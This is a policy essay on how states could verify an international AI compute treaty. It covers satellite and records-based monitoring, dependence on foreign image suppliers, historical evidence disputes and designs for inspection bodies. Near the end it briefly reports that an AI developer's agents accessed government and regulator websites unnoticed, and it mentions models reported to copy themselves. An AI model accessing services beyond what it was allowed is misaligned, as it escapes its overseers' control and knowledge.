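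Earthquake and tsunami monitoring gives states another reason to maintain their centres. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings. A team trained to analyse satellite images for an AI treaty could likewise map floods, illegal logging or unlicensed buildings. This would spread the cost over several ministries and keep analysts in practice when there was little treaty work. But the other work could take them away from the treaty during a flood or an election, so the treaty body would need a guarantee of some of their time.

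### Records, visits and informants

On its own territory, a poor state could learn more from its electricity companies than from satellites. At Colossus, for example, the local utility's announcements gave a much more exact figure for the power supply than analysts could get from the cooling equipment.

Suppose a country has 300 electricity customers with connections above one megawatt, and officials already know that 240 of them are factories, mines, hospitals or other ordinary users. Two officials visiting three sites a day could check the other 60 in a month. On the earlier assumptions, these visits would find almost any grid-connected site with a thousand H100s, which would need 1.4 MW. They could still miss chips inside one of the 240 buildings, as well as sites with their own generators. They would also miss a cluster just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which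 could share a connection with almost any business.

Customs records are better suited to small clusters. The draft treaty's figures imply a price of about $31,000 per H100, so a standard server with eight of them would be worth about $250,000. Ordinary customs codes group such machines with other computers or computer parts, so a government could require importers to name the chip model and give serial numbers for every consignment of computing equipment worth more than $100,000. That would cover a single server but not three loose chips. Smugglers could also undervalue or mislabel their goods, so officials would need to compare declarations with foreign suppliers' sales records.

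Planning permits are useful before the chips arrive. A government could require applicants to state a building's intended power supply, cooling and owner, and send the treaty body a copy of every application for a building above a set size. This would add little work if the planning office already kept good records. Where builders routinely start without permits, officials could use free satellite images to find sites to ask about.

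These methods are much less useful for watching another country, because foreigners can read only the records that its government or companies publish. American permits and utility announcements have helped analysts find and measure many data centres. The same effort would reveal less about more secretive countries. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring particularly for places such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If poorer states relied mainly on public records, they would examine American sites more closely than Chinese ones. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by requiring all members to disclose electricity connections above a threshold such as 10 MW.

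Informants can reveal what a government has kept out of its records. If 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. In practice, their decisions are not independent, since colleagues may share loyalties and a fear of prison, so a government that chose its staff carefully could keep the chance much lower. A small state could make reports more likely by offering informants a secure way to make contact, legal protection and, if they are foreign, a safe place to live. It would have to expect pressure from the country those foreign informants had left.

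Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so officials would have to check them. A report that included an address would tell them where to look. At $15 per square kilometre, an image of the surrounding 25 square kilometres would cost $375. If it showed new transformers and rows of cooling units, the state would have grounds to request an inspection. If it showed only what looked like an ordinary warehouse, officials would need other evidence, such as a delivery record or a second witness, because a small data centre could look the same.

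## The risks of depending on technology owned by powerful states

Most of the tools that would help a poorer state take part in verification, such as images, meters and analysis software, would come from outside suppliers. A supplier might cut off access, provide selective or incorrect evidence, spy under cover of the monitoring, or use its control of the equipment to pressure the state. Rich states also depend on others, and even the United States gets its most advanced chips largely from Taiwan, but they can usually withhold something in return.

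### When access stops

In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts in a government programme that gave allies access to commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar. The United States restored access within days, after Ukraine accepted a US ceasefire proposal on 11 March. Maxar had not broken a contract with Ukraine, because its customer was the US government, which decided who else could use the images and withdrew Ukraine's access when it wanted something from Kyiv. During the suspension, Ukraine still had intelligence from France and images from an ICEYE radar satellite, to which a Ukrainian charity had bought access in 2022.

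The US government also has legal power over what companies sell. Under a 1992 law, American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and rules from 2020 let the Commerce Department order many of them to limit collection or distribution temporarily on national security or foreign policy grounds. A 1996 law bars them from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. In practice, the limit was two-metre pixels until 2020, which is too coarse to count the fans on a data centre. The government then lowered it to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were already selling images sharper than two metres.

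A government can restrict access to satellite images by buying exclusive rights to them instead of ordering companies to withhold them. In October 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan for about $1.9 million a month. The US government is still the industry's largest customer, so its requests carry considerable weight, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in the *New York Times*.

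The 2026 war with Iran led to the widest restrictions on satellite images so far. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. Journalists used satellite images to show that the missile was probably American, and news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet first held back new images of the Middle East for two weeks, then on 4 April withdrew them all from the public at the US government's request. The official concern was that Iran might use the images to choose targets. But the US was itself a party to the events that the images helped to investigate.

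The European Union's free Sentinel images were also delayed. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Williams (2026) found four regions where they appeared a day late. The EU had announced only one of these delays, over the Gulf of Oman. American officials requested that delay on 26 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The Council agreed on 13 July, six days after the United States resumed its attacks on Iran (Al Arabiya English, *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release*, 2026). The coordinates in the decision enclose roughly 105,000 square kilometres of sea, but Williams found that the delay covered a larger area.

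| Supplier | Restriction | What the public was told |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Two-week hold, then a full block on the Middle East from 4 April | The US government had asked for the block |
| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | Limits on who could use images of the conflict | Vantor was following its own policy |
| EU, eastern Mediterranean, Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank | 24-hour delay from 28 March | Nothing until Bellingcat asked in October |
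| EU, Gulf of Oman | 24-hour delay from 15 July | The EU published its decision, annulled it two weeks later and kept the delay |

After Bellingcat's report, the EU acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied. A spokesperson said such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Planet began restoring access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), though in November Militarnyi described it as only partly restored.

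A delay of a day, or even two weeks, would matter little to someone watching a data centre being built over two years, but an indefinite block is more serious. The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates lies in the region that Planet blocked, so a verifier who relied on that company would have had no new images of it. Restrictions imposed for one purpose can also spread beyond it. Planet's covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as American bases.

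Donors can end monitoring without hostile intent, as happened when Norway stopped providing free forest images. In January 2025 a US freeze on foreign aid shut down the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which uses satellite measurements of rainfall and vegetation to predict hunger in about 30 countries. Its website stayed offline for months. A treaty body could lower this risk by collecting several years of funding in advance.

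Having several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If each of three companies has a one-in-ten chance of stopping sales in a crisis and they decide separately, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If all three follow the same government, the chance is still one in ten. In 2026 Planet, Vantor and the EU all restricted images of the same region within weeks of one another, but Chinese sellers did not. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped covering.

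A small state would do well to buy images of American sites from a Chinese company and images of Chinese sites from an American one, because neither seller's government has much reason to protect its rival. Either seller might exaggerate a violation, though, so the buyer should check important images against images from a third country, such as India or South Korea.

Contracts offer weaker protection because they can't oblige a company to disobey its own government, but they can limit the damage. The buyer could insist on a permanent right to keep its images, delivery of each image within hours, and immediate notice of any restriction. Without that notice, a verifier may blame cloud or a missed pass for a gap in the images instead of treating it as unexplained.

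### Evidence that others cannot check

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and drawings of mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. He wanted to prove that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Two of the photographs showed munitions bunkers at Taji, near Baghdad. In the first, from November 2002, Powell pointed to what he called a decontamination vehicle, which he said was a sign of chemical weapons inside. In the second, from late December, the vehicle was gone, and Powell said Iraq had cleaned up the site before UN inspectors arrived.

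Council members could see the pictures but not the rest of the evidence behind them. However, they had their own inspectors in Iraq. Nine days later, Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA and now led the chemical and biological inspections, told the Council that Iraq had declared the Taji site and would have expected inspectors to visit it, that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart, and that the movements could just as easily have been routine. In March the IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Inspectors did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and began destroying them. But after the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

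Some of the errors could easily recur with data centres. A US presidential commission later found that analysts had partly mistaken an increase in satellite coverage for an increase in activity. If satellites photograph a depot twice as often, they will record about twice as many lorries even if traffic has not changed. An analyst who switched from monthly to weekly images of a suspicious building could make the same mistake. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. American analysts worked largely from reports of those interviews, so even the most powerful state in the world was relying on evidence it could not properly check.

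The inspectors' findings gave doubtful Security Council members evidence to weigh against the American case, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise the war but invaded Iraq anyway. Independent evidence can deny a powerful state the support of others even if it cannot stop that state from acting.

A dispute in 2026 was harder to judge because the evidence was faint. In February, American officials alleged that China had secretly tested a nuclear device at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the explosion in a large underground chamber. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), the officials cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, which they said looked like a single explosion rather than an earthquake or mining. The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, replied that its network had detected two very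 small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can assess a cause with confidence. China denied the charge but did not comment on the events.

A rule that seismologists often use for explosions in hard rock gives an idea of the sizes involved:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotonnes)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about five tonnes of TNT in solid rock. A large cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes in such a cavity might look the same. The signal could therefore have come from a small nuclear test or from something that was not nuclear. Inspectors could have looked for physical traces at the site, but inspections under the treaty cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and evidence has been fading since 2020.

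Mukhatzhanova and Alvira were certain that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. Iraq is an obvious reason for such caution, but there are others. The group was also reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification of the test ban treaty, even though Russia had done so openly, so better evidence would not always have changed the group's position.

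Satellite images can also be forged or misread. *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (וולמן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-manipulated pictures and dummy targets in the war with Iran.

The best protection against selective evidence is access to the original data. The 2026 allegation was better than Powell's presentation in this way, because Makanchi is one of the test ban network's own stations and other signatories with a working national data centre could examine the same recording. Intelligence agencies are much less willing to release raw satellite images, which could reveal what their satellites can see. An accuser can instead give only a location and a date. Any government could then order its own commercial image of the place, for about $375 at the prices used earlier. This would help to check a claim about a building, but not one about a training run that had already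 finished.

An accused state would also want to see pictures of its own territory. The UN General Assembly addressed this in a 1986 resolution containing fifteen principles on remote sensing. The twelfth principle gives a photographed state access to data on its territory as soon as they are produced, on a non-discriminatory basis and at reasonable cost. The same terms apply to analysed information about its territory held by states that take part in remote sensing.

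The principles would have limited use under an AI treaty. They are not legally binding, and they define remote sensing as observation for managing natural resources, land use and the environment, which excludes military intelligence. They also give a state no right to images of anyone else's territory, so they would not help a country that wanted to check China or the United States. Such a country could still use them as a model. An AI treaty could give any accused member every image used against it, together with earlier images of the same place, so that it could show, for example, that a supposedly new cooling plant had stood there for years.

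Open methods make shared data more useful because other analysts can repeat the calculation. Three days after Planet's full block, Bellingcat released a damage map of Iran and the Gulf that used Sentinel radar, according to MiGFlug (2026). Its software compares each pixel's average radar echo before and after a chosen date:

t = (average after − average before) ÷ (usual variation × √(1/number before + 1/number after))

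If a pixel averaged 10 units in twelve earlier images and 13 in four later ones, and usually varied by one unit, *t* would be about 5, a change unlikely to be chance. The same test could flag construction at an undeclared site. But a cheat could also study a published method to learn what to disguise, and the map still depended on a satellite programme whose owner was delaying some of its images.

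### Spying under cover of verification

States that let monitors in may also fear that the monitors will collect other information. In the test ban talks of 1994 to 1996, this fear centred on the use of national intelligence as a basis for inspections. The talks had made good progress on the treaty's seismic stations and other sensors, but at the end of 1995 the draft still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, singled out six unresolved issues, including on-site inspections.

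The United States wanted members to be able to request an inspection using evidence from their own satellites and sensors, because the shared network might miss a small or muffled test. It also wanted inspections to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop them. China wanted only the shared network's data to count. It argued that a few rich states owned most of the national systems and could use them selectively, and that accepting intelligence would legitimise spying. Pakistan objected on similar grounds. Iran would accept a secondary role for national systems but wanted them phased out as the shared network improved. Israel, though close to the United States, also worried that other states would abuse inspections to look at sensitive sites.

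Another proposal, from Germany and Sweden, would have banned preparations for a test. This would have made intelligence even more important, because satellites can sometimes detect preparations but seismometers cannot. The two countries withdrew the proposal, and Germany instead suggested letting the council consider violations that seemed imminent. Negotiators eventually dropped that too, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

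The final text, in Article IV, lets a member base its request on data from the shared network, technical information from national means, or both. National information qualifies only if the state obtained it "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the council's 51 members, a compromise halfway between a simple majority of 26 and the two-thirds majority of 34 that China had wanted. The council must decide within 96 hours. If it finds a request frivolous or abusive, it may charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections. The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to testing.

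China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including "the use of espionage or human intelligence". Iran stated that national technical means did not include information from spies. Reports in 1999 of hidden American antennas in Iraq made these concerns look reasonable.

An AI treaty could borrow most of this compromise, but not the restriction to technical information. The best evidence of a small cluster of chips might be an employee's testimony, which could not be the basis for an inspection under the test ban's wording. Drafters might admit such testimony if the witness came forward voluntarily and the treaty's own staff could question them. Direct questioning would also have exposed the problem with Curveball. China and others would probably still object that nobody can reliably tell a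 whistleblower from a recruited agent.

A state that depends on foreign images can also give away its own secrets. When it orders a picture of a building, the seller learns what the state suspects, and the seller's government may find out. If the building is in the seller's country, the suspect might be warned. The state could hide its interest by ordering images of nineteen other sites at the same time, but this would raise the bill from $375 to $7,500. Alternatively, the treaty body could combine its members' requests into regular bulk orders, so that no single purchase revealed much.

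### Control of the instruments

A monitoring device needs chips, software updates and often a cloud service to store and process its data. A few countries supply most of these. Their governments can use export controls and sanctions to block supplies to a customer, including an international organisation.

In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days. A treaty body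 could reduce the risk of losing service in this way by keeping its data on machines it controls, using software that others can maintain, and making its suppliers answerable to a court outside their home country.

The same concern has already arisen over AI chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American legislators for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulators published no evidence of any. Still, the episode shows how a government could see a verification feature it did not design as a security risk.

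The danger a device poses depends greatly on what it can do. A power meter that someone else controls can report false readings or stop reporting, but it can't switch off a data centre. Some researchers have proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid digital permit, which a regulator would renew every few weeks. Such chips could enforce a limit on training very effectively, but they would also let whoever held the key for signing permits shut down another country's hospitals, banks and public services along with any forbidden work.

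Cryptography can divide the power to renew a chip's permit among several states. For example, nine states could each hold part of the key, and any five could renew a permit. Four hostile states could then neither issue a permit in secret nor block a renewal, since the other five could still sign it. This protects well against abuse by one government, but not against abuse by a majority that depends on the same ally. The chip's manufacturer could also still refuse repairs or supply a malicious update, so states would need to keep spare parts at home and approve updates before installing them. For most countries, meters and seals that cannot disable anything would be a safer place to start.

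Host governments might also gain some leverage from the equipment in their territory. An American or Chinese company with a large data centre in Malaysia could lose buildings, power contracts and customers if its home government abuses the monitoring. But the host would also suffer if the data centre closed, and would usually suffer more unless it had other suppliers.

### Why dependent access may still be worth having

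A state that refuses foreign images because the supplier might cut off access will have none from the start. Ukraine used American images for three years before it lost access for a few days, and what it had learned from them remained useful. The IAEA would have had a much weaker case against North Korea in 1993 without American satellite images. If a government has only a few analysts and no prospect of launching satellites, its practical alternative to relying on foreign images is often to accept the great powers' claims without checking them.

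That argument is strongest for things a state keeps if the supplier withdraws, such as archived images and analysts' skills. It is much weaker for evidence that a state needs immediately. Suppliers are most likely to restrict images during a crisis, so even if a state loses access for only one week a year, that may be the week in which the treaty's council has to vote on an accusation.

Relying on another state's data can even leave a government worse off. It might close its own monitoring office because free data seem to make it unnecessary, or mistake a supplier's silence for proof that nothing is wrong. It might also accept obligations on the assumption that the data would keep coming. A treaty could guard against this last danger by suspending a member's duty to act on a finding until it can examine the evidence. The great powers might resist such a clause because it would let a reluctant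 member delay enforcement. Giving the member a fixed period, perhaps two weeks from receiving the data, would limit that delay, and a supplier that withheld evidence still could not require the member to act.

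## Who should run the monitoring

An AI treaty would have to settle who collects the evidence, who may see it and who can order an inspection. The great powers could keep these jobs or hand them to an international inspectorate. Smaller states could pool their satellites and analysts. Independent researchers already publish estimates of what many data centres contain, and could keep doing so regardless of what governments decided. A treaty could combine these arrangements, but each gives power to different people.

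### The United States and China in charge

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Article X forbids it to filter or withhold anything. The two countries also run their own verification efforts, which rely on their intelligence agencies. Other members may use whatever satellites and sensors they have, protected by a non-interference clause like the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1972, but they have no right to the full data.

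Any member may request a challenge inspection, but both powers must approve it because the executive council they would found acts only by consensus. Once they approve, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and until then officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the requesting state must accept the inspectors. No country has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

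The two powers would also control lawful research in other countries. A Brazilian university that planned a training run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre, and either could refuse. American and Chinese developers would need the same two approvals.

Scher and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without these two countries, and they expect each to insist on verification based on its own analysis. Parallel national efforts take little autonomy from the two powers and don't hamper spying they would do anyway. To replace those efforts, the technical body would need its own intelligence service, which the draft's commentary calls unprecedented. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes. Its members pay the regular budget, so poor states outside it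 would owe nothing.

The main weakness is the veto. The draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the draft, a single veto can block an inspection, even if it comes from the country under suspicion. A veto can also block appeals. A member can ask a suspected violator for an explanation, due within five days, and then take the matter to the council. The council also reviews any "protective action", which may include an attack on a data centre. If the United States bombed a state's data centre, that state would have to complain to a council on which the United States had a veto.

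The draft allows the council to grow, but under the consensus rule this could make justified inspections even harder to approve. If each member independently had an 80% chance of approving a justified inspection, two members would both approve it 64% of the time. Five members would all approve it only 33% of the time, but a simple majority of the five would approve it 94% of the time. More states can share control without paralysing the council only if the consensus rule is dropped.

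Another solution comes from older treaties. Under New START, each side could make a fixed number of visits a year that the other could not refuse. An AI treaty could give the United States and China each a similar quota for visits to the other's territory, and let the remaining members share a third quota. New START's visits were to declared bases, though, and both governments would find it harder to accept a right to enter any building.

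### An inspectorate that needs no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would work with industry as the OPCW does and collect data continuously as the test ban's network does. It would gather power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and any readings companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked. The system would include the automatic challenge inspections described earlier.

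An inspectorate could give Rwanda the same findings as the United States. Treaty negotiators have also tended to choose institutions for the most contentious work. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, another product of the Alva Myrdal Centre's research sprint, reports that institutional bodies conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the centre's data, although they run only 21% of all the mechanisms. The sample is small and consists of treaty provisions, which states may leave unused for decades, as they did with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

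Automatic triggers would need extremely reliable data. Suppose the inspectorate's software checked 2,000 sites daily, with one false alarm in every 1,000 checks. It would raise about 730 false alarms a year. If each took four inspectors a week to resolve, and an inspector could spend 40 weeks a year in the field, false alarms alone would occupy 73 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100. One false alarm in every 10,000 checks would occupy only seven, but the less sensitive software would miss more violations. Choosing the false-alarm rate would be as political as choosing the number of inspections was in 1963, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it to future work. A state could also avoid setting off the trigger by withholding the data that companies were supposed to volunteer.

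The harder problem is persuading powerful states to create an international inspectorate. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. It attributes the agreements of the 1990s to a brief period when rivals felt highly vulnerable but had some trust in each other. Chennery and colleagues would therefore start with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories and prepare the international inspectorate in the meantime.

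Access to chips could encourage states to join. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The threat would be credible because only one to three companies make the necessary equipment at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 for each nuclear-related item under multilateral export controls. It would work best against countries that import all their chips. The agency would have the least leverage over the United States, which controls much of the supply, and China, which increasingly makes its own chips, even though these are the two states that most need monitoring.

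### States that pool their satellites and experts

In 1978, when the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else in photographing the Earth from orbit, the French Government proposed in a memorandum an International Satellite Monitoring Agency so that all countries could benefit from such images. It would be a UN agency open to every member state. At first it would only analyse images from states that owned satellites. Later it would build stations to receive data directly from those satellites, and finally it would acquire its own satellites. Compulsory contributions, voluntary payments and fees for monitoring particular treaties would pay for it, and an arbitration committee would settle disputes.

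To protect sovereignty, the plan let the agency monitor an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed. A government that suspected another of a breach could report it, but the agency needed the suspect's consent to investigate. The Security Council could also act, but its permanent members had a veto.

*Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) reports that the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to study the proposed agency. Of the 38 governments that sent comments, only the United States and Cuba disapproved. The Netherlands saw the agency as a way to help states that could not launch satellites, though by 1982 it doubted that every country would accept such indiscriminate collection of information.

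The United Nations study that followed, *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*, concluded that the agency was technically feasible and that international law did not prohibit it. Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, puts the yearly cost of a four-satellite version at well under 1% of world arms spending. This is a loose limit, because the world then spent more than $500 billion a year on arms, and 1% of that was more than $5 billion.

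The superpowers stopped the project. The United States argued that members would never agree on how to make decisions or who could see the data, that analysts needed other intelligence to interpret the images, and that the parties to a treaty were best placed to verify it. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that had no link to actual disarmament. In 1982 the General Assembly asked for practical arrangements by 126 votes to nine, with the Soviet Union voting against and the United States abstaining. The Secretary-General replied the next year that the Assembly would have to decide on a legal process for creating the agency, and the Assembly did not formally consider the proposal again in the following years. The majority could do little without the superpowers, because the agency would have depended on their satellites in its first two stages.

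Commercial images have since removed much of that obstacle. In 1986 Dorn suggested that the agency begin by analysing pictures from the French SPOT satellite, which had a resolution of 10 metres. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, Hashimoto (1994) proposed reviving the agency with both civilian and military satellites. European states opened a shared satellite centre in Spain in the 1990s, which the European Union now runs. An agency for an AI treaty could begin with the shared purchase of images described earlier.

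The American objection about decisions still applies. Members would have to agree on which sites to photograph, and many would want pictures of their neighbours but object to their neighbours having pictures of them. A fixed list of declared sites, with equal access for all members, would avoid most of these arguments, but it would not help a member search for a secret site. Suppliers could still withhold images in a crisis, and no image would show what the chips were computing.

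States without satellites can also contribute people and instruments. In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania formed the Six-Nation Initiative to press for a halt to nuclear testing. Two years later they offered to send experts and instruments to the American and Soviet test sites to verify a halt. The Soviet Union, which had already suspended its own tests, was willing, but the United States wanted to continue testing and declined. In 1988 the six called for a permanent multilateral verification system. Dorn lists this among 28 proposals for international verification since 1945, another of which led to the IAEA.

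Neither side had reason to regard all six as its rival's agents, an advantage that a superpower could not offer. A group of middle powers could play a similar part in monitoring AI, with Indian or Swedish staff looking after the meters and seals at American and Chinese data centres. They would still need both governments to let them in.

Interest in joint action returned in 2026. The Finland–Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models has signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. It proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) points out that states must first agree on the thresholds and be able to tell when a model has crossed one. Developers often use their most capable models internally before release, or without ever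 releasing them. Bello therefore wants Canada and the European Union to jointly demand visibility into developers' models.

Governments that examine the same model could still disagree about it. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves in a way that crossed a danger line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed that line. A group of states would need to agree on a test in advance, or each government could cite whichever result it preferred.

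A coalition could even write its own treaty. Wan and colleagues recommend this for autonomous weapons and cite the negotiations on cluster munitions that began in 2007. Participating states accepted the goal before talks began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no state had a veto, and included civil society groups. The talks produced a convention that 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not. This method suits a weapon that many armies own, but a compute limit without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI chips. Its members could still develop shared inspection methods and offer them to the great powers later.

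### Researchers who publish their evidence

In 1986 private American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, installed seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site with Moscow's permission. This was close to what the Six-Nation Initiative had offered, and Dorn calls the arrangement unprecedented. The scientists needed no treaty, but they could work there only as long as the Soviet government allowed it.

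Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists need no such permission to choose data centres and study satellite images of them. Because they publish their methods, other analysts can correct their errors. This kind of monitoring also costs little, about $170,000 a year in the earlier example of 30 sites and two analysts. A poor state could start with the published estimates and spend its own money on the sites that worried it most.

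Outsiders can notice what the people responsible have missed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to notice that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US financial regulator, and that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. That case concerned the behaviour of AI systems, not treaty compliance, but a company or state that monitors itself without outside checks could overlook a violation in the same way.

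But public researchers have no right of access, and no government has to answer them. They also depend on their funders and on the companies that sell images. A treaty could give their work some official weight without making them inspectors. It could require the treaty body to ask the state concerned for an explanation if a public report met agreed standards, such as including original images and confirmation by a second team. The council could still refuse an inspection.

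### Access, burden and recourse

In 2026 a team at Apart Research's Global South AI Safety Hackathon coded 128 arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the power to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind. Inspection rights and heavy obligations were concentrated in agreements between two states. Agreements with many members gave more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

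This is an early result from a hackathon where teams had 48 hours to produce reports of four to eight pages, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. The link between access and burden is also partly true by definition, because one state's right to inspect is another's duty to admit inspectors. Wan and colleagues, who also examined 128 agreements from the database, found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Such agreements involve little access and little burden, so the two would appear to rise together even if they were unrelated among the stricter treaties.

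The finding about recourse is more useful, because negotiators can easily neglect it while they argue over inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues fits the pattern. It contains detailed powers to monitor chips, training runs and researchers, but a state that disputes a finding can appeal only to the council that made it. The three measures, with cost and speed, also help to compare the four designs:

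| Design | Access | Recourse | Burden | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers lead | Complete for the United States and China; others see what the council shares | Appeal to a council where either power can block action | Heavy for every member | Council members pay; existing intelligence agencies do much of the work | Entry within 24 hours of approval, but no deadline for approval |
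| International inspectorate | Findings available to all; inspectors can enter sites | Depends on the treaty; could include an independent panel | Heaviest for states with many data centres | Probably over $100 million a year, judging by the test ban organisation | Quick once running, but slow to create |
| Pooled means | Good for large buildings, poor for computation | Arbitration, in the French plan | Light, unless members also send inspectors | About $4 million a year for images of 500 sites, plus staff | Could start soon with commercial images |
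| Independent researchers | Public evidence only | Public reply or correction | None | About $170,000 a year for 30 sites | Can publish at once, but cannot compel an answer |

A treaty could more easily improve states' ability to contest accusations than their access to monitoring. It could let an accused state see the evidence, bring its own experts, and appeal to a panel with no members from either the accused or the accusing state. It could also bar council members from voting on inspections of their own territory. None of this requires new satellites or chips, but the great powers would have to accept limits on their control.

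### Whether unequal rules last

The hackathon team's work led to the stronger claim that unequal regimes are unstable as well as unfair. The main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It recognises five nuclear powers, which promised to pursue disarmament, and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors to verify that they have. India refused to join what it called a discriminatory treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Ten years later the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their restrictions on trade with states outside the treaty. On this reading, India gained standing by rejecting unequal rules, and other states could learn from its success.

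India may have wanted the bomb anyway. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later. A fairer treaty would not have removed that threat. India also waited a quarter of a century after its first test before openly building an arsenal, so the benefit of staying out of the treaty came slowly.

The treaty's membership is even harder to reconcile with the claim. 191 states have joined the NPT. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never did, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, despite its inequality. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

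Membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not prove that states consider it fair, because they had other reasons to join, including their neighbours' restraint, help with nuclear power, and pressure or protection from allies. The InterAction Council's *Nuclear Disarmament and Security in the Current Crisis in International Relations* describes developing countries that believed they had been duped into renouncing nuclear weapons while the superpowers hardly reduced theirs. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* reports that the 2026 NPT review conference, like the two before it, ended without a consensus document.

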